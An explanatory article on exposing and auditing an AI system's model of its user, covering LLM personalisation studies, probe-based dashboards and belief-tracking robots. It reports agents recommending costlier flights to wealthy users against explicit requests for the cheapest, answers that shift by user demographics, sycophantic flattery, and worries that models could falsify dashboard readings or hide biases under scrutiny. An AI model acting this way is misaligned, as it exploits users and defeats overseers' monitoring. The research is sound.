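# Making an AI system's model of its user inspectable: lessons from belief-tracking robots

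## What a model of the user is and why people want to see it

A user model is what an AI system represents about the person it is dealing with, including who they are, what they want, and what they know and believe. Chatbots form one without being asked, and it affects their answers. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which someone asks a personal AI agent, a chatbot with access to its owner's email and accounts, for the most affordable flight to Chicago. Knowing nothing about its owner, the agent recommends a $91 economy ticket. With access to the inbox, it finds three emails about finance, infers that the owner would pay more for a seat, and recommends a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket is still on sale. Nobody told the agent the owner's net worth or asked it to consider wealth. The case is one of about 325,000 runs across 13 models.

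Their 32 invented users differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, but made the same requests and faced the same list of 200 flights. A difference in price could therefore come only from what the agent had read about them. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. On average, those users got flights costing $85 more than the ones the agents chose with no personal data, while poorer users got flights costing $51 less. OpenAI replied that the ChatGPT version in the test differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). A rich traveller may well want a better seat, so a price gap alone doesn't prove harm. But some agents still recommended more expensive flights to wealthier users who had explicitly asked for the cheapest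 option, which a presumed preference for better seats can't justify.

Whether hiding data from the agent helped depended on which data was hidden. Hiding the financial details almost eliminated the gap on flights, but hiding the employment details widened GPT-5.5's gap on health insurance by 40 per cent, because the model relied more on the remaining data. A list of what an agent is allowed to read therefore doesn't reliably show what it has concluded.

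Ordinary chats give a language model much less information about the user than an inbox does, and the evidence there is weaker. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added real conversations before questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. In some fields, the two models tested answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. Those counts include statistically significant differences of any size. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, measured how large such differences are. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the average gap between the two furthest apart was about $342 a year. Between individual conversations, the advice could differ by $20,000, and the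 topic of the conversation predicted the advice far better than the user's age or gender did. Much of what looks like a reaction to the user may therefore be a reaction to the topic. In either case, the person who gets the lower figure cannot see the cause.

Besides demographics, a system's model of its user includes guesses about what the user wants. When someone asks a chatbot "did I do something wrong?", the answer depends on whether the system takes them to want reassurance or a verdict. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state their assumptions about people who ask such questions, and the most common two-word phrase in the replies was "seeking validation". In their survey, people expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person asked the same thing. A wrong guess about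 what an anxious user wants could therefore produce flattery the user didn't ask for. Refusals can also depend on such guesses. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing the intent a model ascribes to its user changes whether it refuses the same request.

### Explicit and implicit user models

An explicit user model consists of separate statements that people and programs can read and change. Some robots keep one for each person near them, with entries for what that person can see and believes. Older dialogue systems often did something similar. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes programs that picked facts about the user out of a conversation and saved them in an external memory, some of them as plain text.

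An implicit user model is contained in the numbers a neural network computes as it runs and isn't written down as statements. The same paper gives the example of a man who talks to Google's Gemma 2 about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies. The model then treats him as a woman, but this assumption isn't recorded in an entry such as "gender: female" that he could delete.

ChatGPT's saved memories are explicit, but users write few of them. In data from 80 people, the system wrote 96 per cent of the entries, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026). One user had asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that this person loved Nirvana. The entry is an inference, but anyone who opens the memory can read it and delete it. Some of the literature, including *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in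 Large Language Models* (2026), uses "implicit" for cues that a user never states outright. The Nirvana entry is implicit in that sense, but it is stored explicitly, which is what matters for inspection.

### What the user is like and what the user believes

Attributes are facts about the user, such as age, income, skill, or what they have come for. A user's beliefs are about the world, and a system that tracks them needs a more complicated record. "The user is a beginner" is either right or wrong. For "The user believes the shop is open", whether the user believes it and whether the shop is open are separate questions, so a system can be right that the user holds the belief and also right that the belief is false. To represent this, it needs one entry for the world and another for the user's view of it. A difference between the two is a belief divergence.

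Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others, and the classic test of it checks whether a child can recognize a false belief. In the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, and a child who points to the box has answered from their own knowledge of where the marble is. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. Most children pass at around age four. The test is useful for machines because it is hard to get the answer "basket" from the marble's actual location alone, although a language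 model that has read many retellings of the story may produce it from memory.

People often conflate a user's attributes with the user's beliefs when they discuss what a system knows about its user. A display of age, gender and income would not reveal whether the system has registered that its user is mistaken about a medicine. Some quantities fall in between. Cheng and colleagues had models score how far "the user is right", which rates the user's beliefs without identifying them. Beliefs may well matter more than attributes for safety. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research nonprofit Transluce, point out that a model that tracks what its user knows could give wrong answers where the user is unlikely to check.

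### Activations, layers and probes

Reading an implicit user model means working with a network's internal numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then revises each list in a series of steps, called layers, using the tokens before it. The numbers at each layer are called activations, and the model computes the next token from those in the last layer. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each token has 5,120 activations at every layer. A property such as the user's age, if it is represented at all, is usually a pattern across many activations rather than a single one.

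A linear probe looks for such a pattern. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the activations, the θ's are the weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found the weights by training on thousands of machine-written conversations in which the user's age, gender, education or social class was fixed beforehand. They added an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activations at the final token of that sentence. They trained a separate probe for each category, such as child or older adult, and repeated the training at every layer to see where the information was easiest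 to read.

A probe can detect only the property its trainers chose. A decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, is more flexible but can make things up. A good score with either tool shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when composing a reply.

### The proposal for a dashboard

The idea that chatbots should display their user models goes back to Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, Harvard computer scientists with a background in data visualisation. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese in 2023 what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese speakers usually have to pick a gender for the listener, and ChatGPT used the masculine and suggested a suit. When she mentioned a dress, it switched to the feminine. In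 *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured that the network has a gender feature for its user in every language, and that Portuguese merely makes it visible.

In their essay, Viégas and Wattenberg compare chatbots with ordinary machines. Cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, but a chatbot gives its user only text. A Tesla's touchscreen shows the cars and lanes that the system has detected, so the driver can judge how far to trust it. Tesla's engineers built that model of the road deliberately, but Viégas and Wattenberg suppose that neural networks develop similar models on their own during training, and that researchers can learn to extract them. They think two of these should always be on screen, the User Model and the System Model. The System Model is the network's model of itself, and might include, for instance, whether it is writing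 fact or fiction.

The essay's argument assumes that such models exist in a readable form. It calls the argument "tentative and untested", acknowledges that language models might be no more than a haphazard collection of statistics, and reports no user studies. It also expects the display to be wrong at times and counts that as an advantage. On a Tesla's screen, neighbouring cars sometimes jump between lanes while the driver waits at a light, which is a useful reminder of the system's limits. Similarly, if a chatbot's estimate of its user shifts between child and adult, the display should show this so that the user can clarify which is right.

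Deciding what to display is harder. A programmer might be offended by a gauge of their skill, and automatic guesses about gender raise other problems. Viégas and Wattenberg would prioritise signs of danger, such as a negative judgement of the user, which they compare to a car's low-fuel warning light. They foresee that malicious users could use the gauges to work towards a harmful answer. They also ask whether a system could learn to make the gauges give false readings. Both worries remain. Participants at a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes feared that models might hide their biases under scrutiny, and that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

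Chen and colleagues had by then built a working prototype, TalkTuner, in the same Harvard laboratory. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the proposal more confidently and extended it from monitoring to control and regulation. They argued that speedometers made speed limits workable, and that gauges for chatbots might do the same for limits on AI. Such instruments can also help developers find faults in a model's training. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into text and found it fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to the cause, a batch of training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated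 replies.

### Exposed, audited, corrected

It must be possible to expose, audit and correct an inspectable user model. Exposing the model means giving an inspector a readout of its content. Auditing it means checking that readout against what the system does. Correcting it means changing the model in a way that changes the system's behaviour. A system can meet one of these requirements while failing the others.

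Exposing a system's model of its user is worth little without an audit, because the readout can be fluent and false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method that traced the Russian replies, gives an example in which the readout claimed that a text contained a phrase about a white jacket when it did not. An inspector can catch that kind of error by rereading the text, but has no such simple way to check a report about the model's view of its user.

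Choi and colleagues get around this by looking at behaviour. They ask the model a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where the user can renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. A good readout should match that belief even when it is false. If a chatbot treats a woman as a man, for example, the accurate readout is "male".

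Correction needs a separate test. If someone changes the user's gender attribute from female to male inside the network, the system's advice on formal dress should change too. Altering a network's activations during a run is called steering. A control that changes the display but not the advice has not corrected anything. Explicit user models are easy to display and edit, but they still need to be audited, because a program can keep an accurate record of its user and base its decisions on something else.

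### Manipulation

Much of the interest in user models comes from a fear of manipulation, which means influencing people in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning and that they would reject if they were aware of them. Personalisation is not manipulative in itself, and few people would object to a chatbot explaining a tax form to a beginner in simpler words.

Definitions disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, the agent with the $601 ticket may not have manipulated anyone, since it is unclear whether a language model intends anything by its choices. Priyanshu and colleagues set the question aside and treat the agent as a function from personal data to prices. The definition above does not require intent either. Choi and colleagues suggest a looser rule of thumb, that a personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. This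 rule would flag the $601 ticket, but it would also flag a mistake that exploited nobody's reasoning.

The other dispute is about concealment, and it matters more for inspection. On some accounts, an influence counts as manipulation only if it is hidden. Showing people the user model and how the system uses it would then end manipulation by definition, even if they kept buying the more expensive ticket. The wording "would reject if they saw them" leaves open what people do once they can see, which experiments can test.

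## How a robot records what a person believes

Some robots need an explicit user model to work out which object a person is referring to. Suppose a person asks a robot for "the video tape", and the robot can see two tapes, one on a table and one inside a cardboard box. The person can see only the tape on the table. A robot that has worked this out can tell which tape the person means without asking. The example comes from *Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction* (Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues, 2017), which describes the robots their group developed at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse. The robots' software treats the word "the" as a sign that the speaker has a known object in mind, so it searches the record it keeps for the speaker instead of its own.

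### From sensors to statements

The Toulouse robots use a camera to identify and locate objects, each of which carries a printed marker similar to a QR code. A Kinect depth camera follows the person's body. Sometimes a motion-capture system also tracks the head, because the robot needs an accurate head position to calculate what the person is looking at. The software combines these measurements in a 3D model of the room, which contains a jointed figure for each person and a model, made in advance, of every object and piece of furniture.

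A module called Spark, short for "spatial reasoning and knowledge", turns this geometry into short statements such as "BOOK isOn TABLE". About ten times a second, it recalculates every relation and passes on the ones that have changed. Some relations are the same for everyone. To decide whether one object is on another, Spark compares the first object's centre of mass with the box-shaped outline of the second. For "next to", it uses a distance limit that grows with the size of the objects, since two neighbouring houses can be further apart than two neighbouring bottles. Other relations, such as left and right, depend on where someone is standing, so Spark computes them separately for each person and for the robot.

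To find out what a person can see, Spark places a virtual camera at the person's eyes. It checks which objects fall within a cone in front of the head and whether anything blocks the view. It uses a narrower cone to find what the person is looking at, and a virtual camera on the hand, aligned with the forearm, to find what they are pointing at. Spark also simulates a small turn of the head to find what the person could see with little effort. To test whether an object is within reach, it calculates whether the person's joints would let them touch it without hitting something else. In *Users’ Belief Awareness in Reinforcement Learning-based Situated Human-Robot Dialogue Management*, Ferreira, Milliez and colleagues (2015) used Spark in a robot that takes spoken orders, but with a simpler test that counts an object as within reach if it is less than a metre away.

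This perspective-taking shows what a person could see, but inferring what they believe requires an assumption. Ferreira and colleagues assume that if an object is inside the person's cone of vision and nothing blocks it, the person sees it and knows where it is. People often overlook things in plain view, and the robot's record does not account for this.

### A separate record for each person

Spark sends its statements to Oro, a central knowledge base that the robot's other modules also read from and write to. When the robot detects a new person, Oro starts a new set of statements for them. All the sets share general definitions, such as that a bottle is a graspable, cylindrical container between 10 and 30 centimetres long. Each set also has its own statements about the current scene, based on what Spark calculates for that person.

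The sets have to be separate so that each stays consistent. If the robot can see a book but the person can't, the robot needs to store both "BOOK isVisible true" and "BOOK isVisible false". In a single set these would contradict each other, and the program that draws inferences from the statements would report an error. The same program can reject a false statement from a user. If someone tells the robot that a car is a bottle, the program can detect that the sizes don't match.

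Lemaignan and colleagues print the two records for a scene in which a robot and a person face each other across a table with three video tapes and a pink box. In both records, all three tapes are on the table and visible to both parties. The records differ on reach. The robot can reach only the black and grey tapes, and the person can reach only the white tape and the pink box. Anyone who knows the names of the objects can check the records against the scene.

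The Toulouse system is also easier to inspect because Spark writes down all the spatial relations in advance, so the whole record is available in one place at any moment. KnowRob, a comparable system, works out a spatial relation only when some part of the robot requests it. Lemaignan and colleagues chose Spark's approach mainly because their robots react to changes in the record and would miss events if it were incomplete, but they also count it as an advantage that the flow of knowledge is easy to observe. A later framework from the same laboratory, *UNDERWORLDS* (2018), includes tools for programmers to examine and alter the robot's models of its surroundings.

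But Oro doesn't contain everything that guides the robot. The planner keeps its list of possible tasks in a separate store because Oro's format can't express them. Oro also contains entries that are meaningful only to the software, such as a tag for things that came up in conversation in the last few seconds. The group says it has not properly separated these entries from the ones a person would understand.

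### When an entry changes

Spark discards a statement about the world as soon as it stops being true. A person's record can't work that way, because people go on believing things after the facts have changed. Ferreira and colleagues therefore use a different rule for it. Suppose that an object has a property, such as its position, with the value A in both records, and that the value then changes to B. The robot's own record changes to B as soon as the robot perceives this. What happens to the entry in the person's record depends on what the person can perceive:

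- If the person can see the new value, or the robot tells them, the entry changes to B.
- If the person can see that A is no longer true but can't see the new value, the entry changes to "unknown".
- Otherwise the entry remains A.

In their example, a woman has seen a red book on her bedside table. While she is away, someone swaps it with a brown book from the kitchen table, and the robot later finds both books in their new places. The accompanying table traces this example, with the added assumption that she had also seen the brown book in the kitchen. Its last three rows are alternatives, each starting from the situation after the swap.

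| Event | Robot's record of the world | Robot's record of her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen both books | Red: bedside table. Brown: kitchen table | Red: bedside table. Brown: kitchen table |
| Someone swaps the books while she is away | Red: kitchen table. Brown: bedside table | Red: bedside table. Brown: kitchen table |
| She looks at the bedside table | Red: kitchen table. Brown: bedside table | Red: unknown. Brown: bedside table |
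| Or she looks at the kitchen table | Red: kitchen table. Brown: bedside table | Red: kitchen table. Brown: unknown |
| Or the robot tells her where the red book is | Red: kitchen table. Brown: bedside table | Red: kitchen table. Brown: kitchen table |

After the swap, both entries in her record differ from the robot's own, so there are two belief divergences. When she looks at the bedside table, she loses her false belief about the red book but doesn't learn where it is, so the robot records its location as "unknown". If the table had been empty, the red book's entry would still have become "unknown", but the brown book's entry would not have changed. The value "unknown" matters because someone who doesn't know where a book is will ask or search, while someone with a false belief will go to the wrong table.

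When the robot tells her about the red book, the entry for the brown book remains false. A person who heard that the red book was in the kitchen might guess that someone had swapped the two, but the rule doesn't account for that inference. It also doesn't account for information from anyone except the robot, so if a housemate phones her about the swap, the robot's record of her beliefs will be wrong until she comes back and looks.

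Even so, separate records and a rule of this kind are enough to pass the Sally-Anne test. The Toulouse group's robots passed it using the system described in *When the robot puts itself in your shoes* (2012), and again using a later version of Spark that Milliez, Warnier and colleagues (2014) describe in *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities*.

Ferreira and colleagues applied the rule only to positions, though they expect it to work equally well for an object's contents or temperature, or for who last handled it. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, describes a robot that also estimates whether each person in a shared task knows the current plan, which steps they think are finished, and whether they know how to do the next one.

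### Running the robot's own reasoning a second time

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin had earlier built a robot at the MIT Media Lab, Leonardo, that records a person's beliefs in a different way (*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, 2009). Leonardo has a humanlike body with 65 degrees of freedom. Its design follows simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's place.

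Leonardo forms its own beliefs in several steps. Its perception software classifies each sensor reading by features such as colour, shape and location, with a score for how confident it is. The belief software then groups readings that seem to come from the same object, merges the result with what it already has on that object, and deletes entries that have gone stale. To model a person, Leonardo runs a second copy of the belief software on different input:

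O′ = { P(o) : o ∈ O and V(o) = 1 }

O is the set of the robot's sensor readings. V(o) is 1 if the person can see the observed object and 0 if not, and P converts the object's position from the robot's point of view to the person's. The second copy therefore receives only what the person could have seen, with positions given from the person's point of view.

Breazeal and colleagues model the person's beliefs with a second copy of the robot's belief system, which has its own memory. They rejected a simpler design, marking each of the robot's own beliefs with whether the person can see the object, because such a label describes only the present moment. In one of their examples, a person watches snacks go into two boxes and leaves the room. Someone then swaps the snacks and closes the boxes. When the person returns, the second copy registers that the boxes are closed, which the person can see,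 but still records each snack as being in its original box.

Because both copies use the same format, Leonardo can also use the person's record to guess what the person wants. If someone tries to open a box that they wrongly believe contains cookies, Leonardo concludes that they want cookies, even though the box now contains chips.

The group tested people on the same tasks as the robot. Twenty participants each sat opposite an actor who was trying to open a locked box to get a snack. The participants had matching snacks and could help by handing one over. In one task, the experimenter swapped the contents of two boxes while the actor was out of the room, so a participant who considered only what was really in the box would offer the wrong snack. Fourteen participants gave the right one, three gave the wrong one, and the other three pointed out where things were. In another task, only one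 of two actors saw the swap. Fourteen participants gave the right snack to the actor who had missed it, and 13 did so for the actor who had seen it. Leonardo can't pick up a packet, so it helped by using a remote control to open a box containing a matching snack. It chose correctly in every task.

This is weak evidence that the robot was better than people at reasoning about beliefs. Some participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who had seen what, and two gave the wrong snack even in a control task where nobody had a false belief. Leonardo had ten motion-capture cameras that tracked reflective markers on the people and objects to the nearest millimetre. The paper also reports one outcome per task for the robot rather than a success rate over many attempts.

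A second experiment, with 41 people, looked at how people learn from a teacher. In one task the teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks but left a blue block empty. The learner could see the blue block, but a barrier hid it from the teacher. The lesson could therefore be "fill every hole" or "fill every hole except the blue block's". Of the 20 people who watched a live teacher, six followed the "fill every hole" rule and one followed a rule that ignored the teacher's viewpoint. Of the 21 who saw only pictures of the blocks on a screen, one followed the "fill every hole" rule and 12 ignored the teacher's viewpoint. A simulated Leonardo learned "fill every hole" when its perspective-taking was on and "fill every hole except the blue block's" when it was off.

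In all four such tasks, the robot's choice matched the most popular human choice. In the task with the blue block, however, only six of the 20 people who watched the live teacher made the most popular choice, and 13 followed various other rules. People with a live teacher also answered by arranging real blocks, while the other group picked an image from a set, so the teacher's presence may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

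### Beliefs about beliefs

The Toulouse robots and Leonardo record what each person believes about the scene, but not what one person thinks another believes. Programmers could add records for that, though the number would rise quickly. With five people, it would take 20 more records, and the next level of beliefs about beliefs would take another 80.

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, replaced the separate records with a single structure. They worked with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, and with dynamic epistemic logic, a branch of logic that describes how events change what people know and believe. Its basic object is a model with three parts:

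- A set of possible worlds, W, each of which is one way the scene could be. One of them is marked as the actual world.
- A labelling, L, which lists the facts that are true in each world, such as "the cube is in box 1" or "Sally sees Anne".
- For each person, an accessibility relation, R, which can be drawn as arrows between worlds. An arrow for Sally from world w to world v means that if w is the actual world, Sally considers v possible.

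Sally believes a statement if it is true in every world that her arrows lead to from the actual world. To find out what Sally thinks Anne believes, the robot follows Sally's arrows and then Anne's. The robot can continue this way to any depth without adding anything to the model.

An action consists of the person who acts and the facts that the action makes true or false. When someone acts, the robot makes two copies of every world. It leaves the first copy unchanged and updates the affected facts in the second, which now contains the actual world. Arrows that start in the second copy stay there for people who saw the action, but lead back to the first copy, where nothing has happened, for people who missed it. A person counts as having seen the action if they could see the person who acted, or if the action changed who they could see, as when someone leaves the room.

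Take the moment in a Sally-Anne test when Sally has put a red cube in box 1 and left. The model has a single world, w, in which the cube is in box 1, and each person has one arrow, from w to itself. Anne now moves the cube, which can be written as a single action:

Anne: { −In(cube, box 1), +In(cube, box 2) }

The update produces two worlds. In w₁ the cube is still in box 1. In w₂, the actual world, it is in box 2. Anne saw the move, so her arrow from w₂ leads to w₂. Sally missed it, so hers leads from w₂ to w₁. Within w₁, both of them have an arrow from w₁ to itself, as before. The robot can now answer questions by following arrows from w₂:

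| Question | Arrows followed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cube? | None | Box 2 |
| Where does Anne believe it is? | Anne's, to w₂ | Box 2 |
| Where does Sally believe it is? | Sally's, to w₁ | Box 1 |
| Where does Anne believe that Sally believes it is? | Anne's to w₂, then Sally's to w₁ | Box 1 |
| Where does Sally believe that Anne believes it is? | Sally's to w₁, then Anne's to w₁ | Box 1 |

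The last two answers are the same, but Anne is right about Sally's belief and Sally is wrong about Anne's.

Sometimes such second-order beliefs are the only false ones. Dissing and Bolander devised a three-person task in which the cube starts in box 1. A leaves, B moves the cube to box 2 and also leaves, and C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B are now both right that the cube is in box 2, but neither saw the other put it there, so each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. A system with one record per person would find no difference in beliefs. The robot answered the questions about this scene correctly using a model with only four worlds, although nobody had programmed it for that particular task.

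For the simpler Sally-Anne test, the researchers ran 25 experiments with 50 people who had never met the robot. The robot identified the false belief in all 25, but in most of them participants had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually when a cube moved so fast that its marker blurred. The result is therefore better evidence for the robot's reasoning than for its ability to follow people who are behaving normally. The researchers say they have proved that the robot will pass any false-belief task made up of actions it supports, but only if its perception makes no mistakes.

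The logic also has trouble correcting a false belief, which the Toulouse rule does easily. In the example above, Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to a world in which the cube is in box 1. In this kind of logic, learning a fact means ruling out the worlds in which it is false. If Sally learned that the cube was in box 2, she would have no possible worlds left, and by the definition of belief she would then believe every statement, including contradictory ones. Dissing and Bolander say that handling such corrections requires at least a plausibility model, which also ranks the worlds by how likely a person thinks they are. For the woman with the two books, the Toulouse robot writes "unknown" or the new position.

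The Toulouse researchers have since moved towards this logic. According to the University of Toulouse, an earlier version of their planner for human-robot teams had trouble refuting false beliefs, and a later version represents the human's perspective as several possible worlds instead of one world with errors in it.

### Where symbolic records break down

A symbolic record can contain only what its vocabulary can express. Spark has terms for position, movement, sight, reach and pointing, and it needs a 3D model of each object in advance. Users can add to the general definitions by speaking. If someone says "learn that cats are animals", the robot checks the statement for contradictions and stores it. It can also store that a person is tired, if the person says so. But it can't observe that someone believes a medicine is safe. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't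 cover false beliefs that come from a person's prior knowledge. These beliefs matter most for a chatbot, because its users are more likely to be mistaken about tax law or a symptom than about where a book is.

The scenes in these experiments are also small. Lemaignan and colleagues typically had about ten objects and two agents, and they saw no slowdown at that size. But Spark recalculates the relations in the entire scene at every step, and going from ten objects to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

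Drawing inferences also takes time, because the reasoning program has to reclassify the whole set of statements whenever a module adds or removes one. For a set with about 100 kinds of thing and 200 individual items, this took around 100 milliseconds, which is as long as one of Spark's cycles and can cause noticeable pauses in a conversation. Faster computers would help, but the delay is also hard to predict, because a simple-looking new statement can suddenly make the reasoning much slower.

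Someone reading the record also can't tell how sure the robot is. Oro's format can barely represent uncertainty, so modules such as Spark resolve doubtful cases internally and output a plain statement. The entry "BOOK isVisible true" looks the same whether the book is directly in front of the person or at the very edge of the cone. Leonardo's beliefs do include confidence scores, but these measure how well a sensor reading matched a category such as "red" or "button". Leonardo still treats whether the person saw the object as a yes-or-no question.

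Errors in perception are harder to find because they don't show up in the record. All of these systems had help that an ordinary home wouldn't provide, such as printed markers on the objects or motion-capture cameras, and Dissing and Bolander state that their model assumes an omniscient robot. Suppose the robot in the example with the two books never finds out about the swap. Its record of the world and its record of the woman's beliefs both still place the red book on the bedside table, so it finds no belief divergence and treats her false belief as true. Comparing the records can't reveal the mistake, because both depend on what the robot has perceived.

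## How robots act on a mismatch of beliefs

When a robot finds that a person's beliefs differ from its own, it has to decide whether to tell them. Announcing every difference would be tiresome, but never speaking would leave people acting on false beliefs until the shared task failed. Researchers have mostly tested their solutions in simulation, and trials with people have had mixed results.

### Making sure that both sides know

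Theories of teamwork hold that partners need mutual belief. Each must believe a fact, believe that the other believes it, believe that the other believes that they believe it, and so on without end. Clodic, Ransan and colleagues (2007), in *A management of mutual belief for human-robot interaction*, noted that a robot can't use this definition directly, because it has no access to a person's beliefs, only to its own estimate of them. The group, from the same Toulouse laboratory as Spark and Oro, rewrote the definition from the robot's side and stopped after four levels. For a robot r, a human h and a fact p, with "Bel" for "believes", these are:

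1. Bel r p
2. Bel r (Bel h p)
3. Bel r (Bel h (Bel r p))
4. Bel r (Bel h (Bel r (Bel h p)))

Suppose p is "the robot has detected the visitor". Rackham, a museum guide robot, reaches level 1 as soon as its camera finds a face, but the visitor may not know that it can do this. If Rackham displays the camera picture with a square around the face, and the visitor looks at the screen, it can add the other three levels. Rackham also showed its planned route on a map of the museum, because visitors had found its first movements incoherent. For safety, Jido, a robot with an arm, must establish that it and the person perceive each other before it moves the arm towards them.

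In conversation, the robot adds the levels one at a time. If it states a fact and the person acknowledges the statement, it adds level 3, that the person believes that the robot believes the fact. It waits for an answer before adding level 2, that the person believes the fact, because people can hear a statement without agreeing with it. If the answer is unclear, such as a movement that might be a nod, the robot records what the person seems to believe and asks for confirmation before adding level 4. Ferreira and colleagues later used a simpler rule for the two books, in which the robot updates the person's entry as soon as it tells them something.

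### Choosing what is worth saying

A robot that tracks several levels of belief for every fact will find many differences, most of them harmless. In 2016, Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami published a system that speaks only about differences that could endanger the plan. *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) describes how the robot uses its estimates of what each partner knows about the task to prevent mistakes, decide when to announce its own actions, and interpret a partner's failure to act. Devin evaluated the complete system in simulation and then with real robots in a user study.

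Devin and Alami's robot looks for divergences during the task. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) predicts them while the robot is still planning. It goes through the possible sequences of actions and updates separate beliefs for the robot and the human after each action. The human's beliefs can change in four ways: when the human does something, watches someone else do it, looks at the scene, or hears about it.

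The planner also needs information about which facts people can see for themselves. In one example, a robot adds sugar to a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he isn't paying attention. When he looks again, he notices that the cup has moved but can't tell that the coffee contains sugar. Favier and colleagues call the cup's position observable and the sugar inferrable, meaning that he would know about it only if he had watched the robot add it. The person who writes the planning model has to classify every fact in this way.

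To decide whether a divergence is worth mentioning, the planner compares what the person could do next according to their own beliefs with what they could do according to the robot's. If A(B) is the set of actions that are possible given the beliefs B, a divergence is relevant when

A(B_human) ≠ A(B_robot)

A mismatch is also relevant if an action would have different effects under the robot's beliefs and the person's. The planner then looks for the fewest facts the robot needs to tell the person. It tries correcting one false belief, then two, and so on, until the remaining false beliefs make no difference.

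Favier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a human cooking pasta. The robot adds the salt and turns on the stove. The human fetches the pasta from another room, but can only pour it in once the water is salted and the stove is on. The table shows the plan in which she leaves first.

| Event | Facts | Robot's record of her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in the kitchen | Stove off, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
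| She leaves, and the robot turns on the stove and adds salt | Stove on, salt in the pot | Stove off, no salt |
| She returns with the pasta | Stove on, salt in the pot | Stove on, no salt |
| The robot tells her about the salt | Stove on, salt in the pot | Stove on, salt in the pot |
| She pours in the pasta | Pasta in the pot | Pasta in the pot |

The robot doesn't mention the stove, because she can see it. Without the message about the salt, she might wait indefinitely for the robot to add some. If she had stayed in the kitchen and watched, the robot would have had no reason to speak.

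The researchers compared this planner with their previous one, which treated the human as knowing everything that happened. They used the pasta task and a shared box-packing task, each with 512 starting situations. The human and the robot began with different beliefs in 448 of these. The new planner found a workable plan every time, and the old one did so in 21.8 per cent of cases. Since the old planner always succeeded when the beliefs matched at the start, it must have solved only about a tenth of the situations in which they differed. About 62 per cent of the new planner's plans included a message from the robot. Therefore, at least a quarter of all its plans began with different beliefs but needed no message, usually because the person would see the truth for themselves.

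No people took part in these tests, and a plan counted as successful if it worked in the planner's own model of the task. In that model, the robot always knows the facts and people never doubt their beliefs. The planner makes the robot speak about every relevant divergence, without checking whether the person's mistake would harm the task. It also handles absence poorly. If someone in the kitchen wrongly believes that the pasta is there, looking around doesn't correct the belief in the model, because "the pasta is not in the kitchen" isn't one of its facts, so the robot has to tell them.

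### Planning for a person who is unsure

The woman in the pasta example comes back convinced that there is no salt in the pot. A real person would probably guess that the robot had kept working, but be unsure how much it had done. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) represents this uncertainty with possible worlds, using the same logic as Dissing and Bolander's Pepper robot.

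In the main example, a robot and a human have to sort cubes from two tables into two opaque boxes, with each table's cubes in a separate box. While the human fetches a white cube from the far table, the robot moves a red cube from the main table into box 1. As far as the human knows, the red cube could be on the main table, in the robot's hand or in either box, so the planner keeps four possible worlds. When the human returns and sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, the planner deletes those two worlds. The human still can't tell which box holds the red cube, and so doesn't know which one to use for the white cube.

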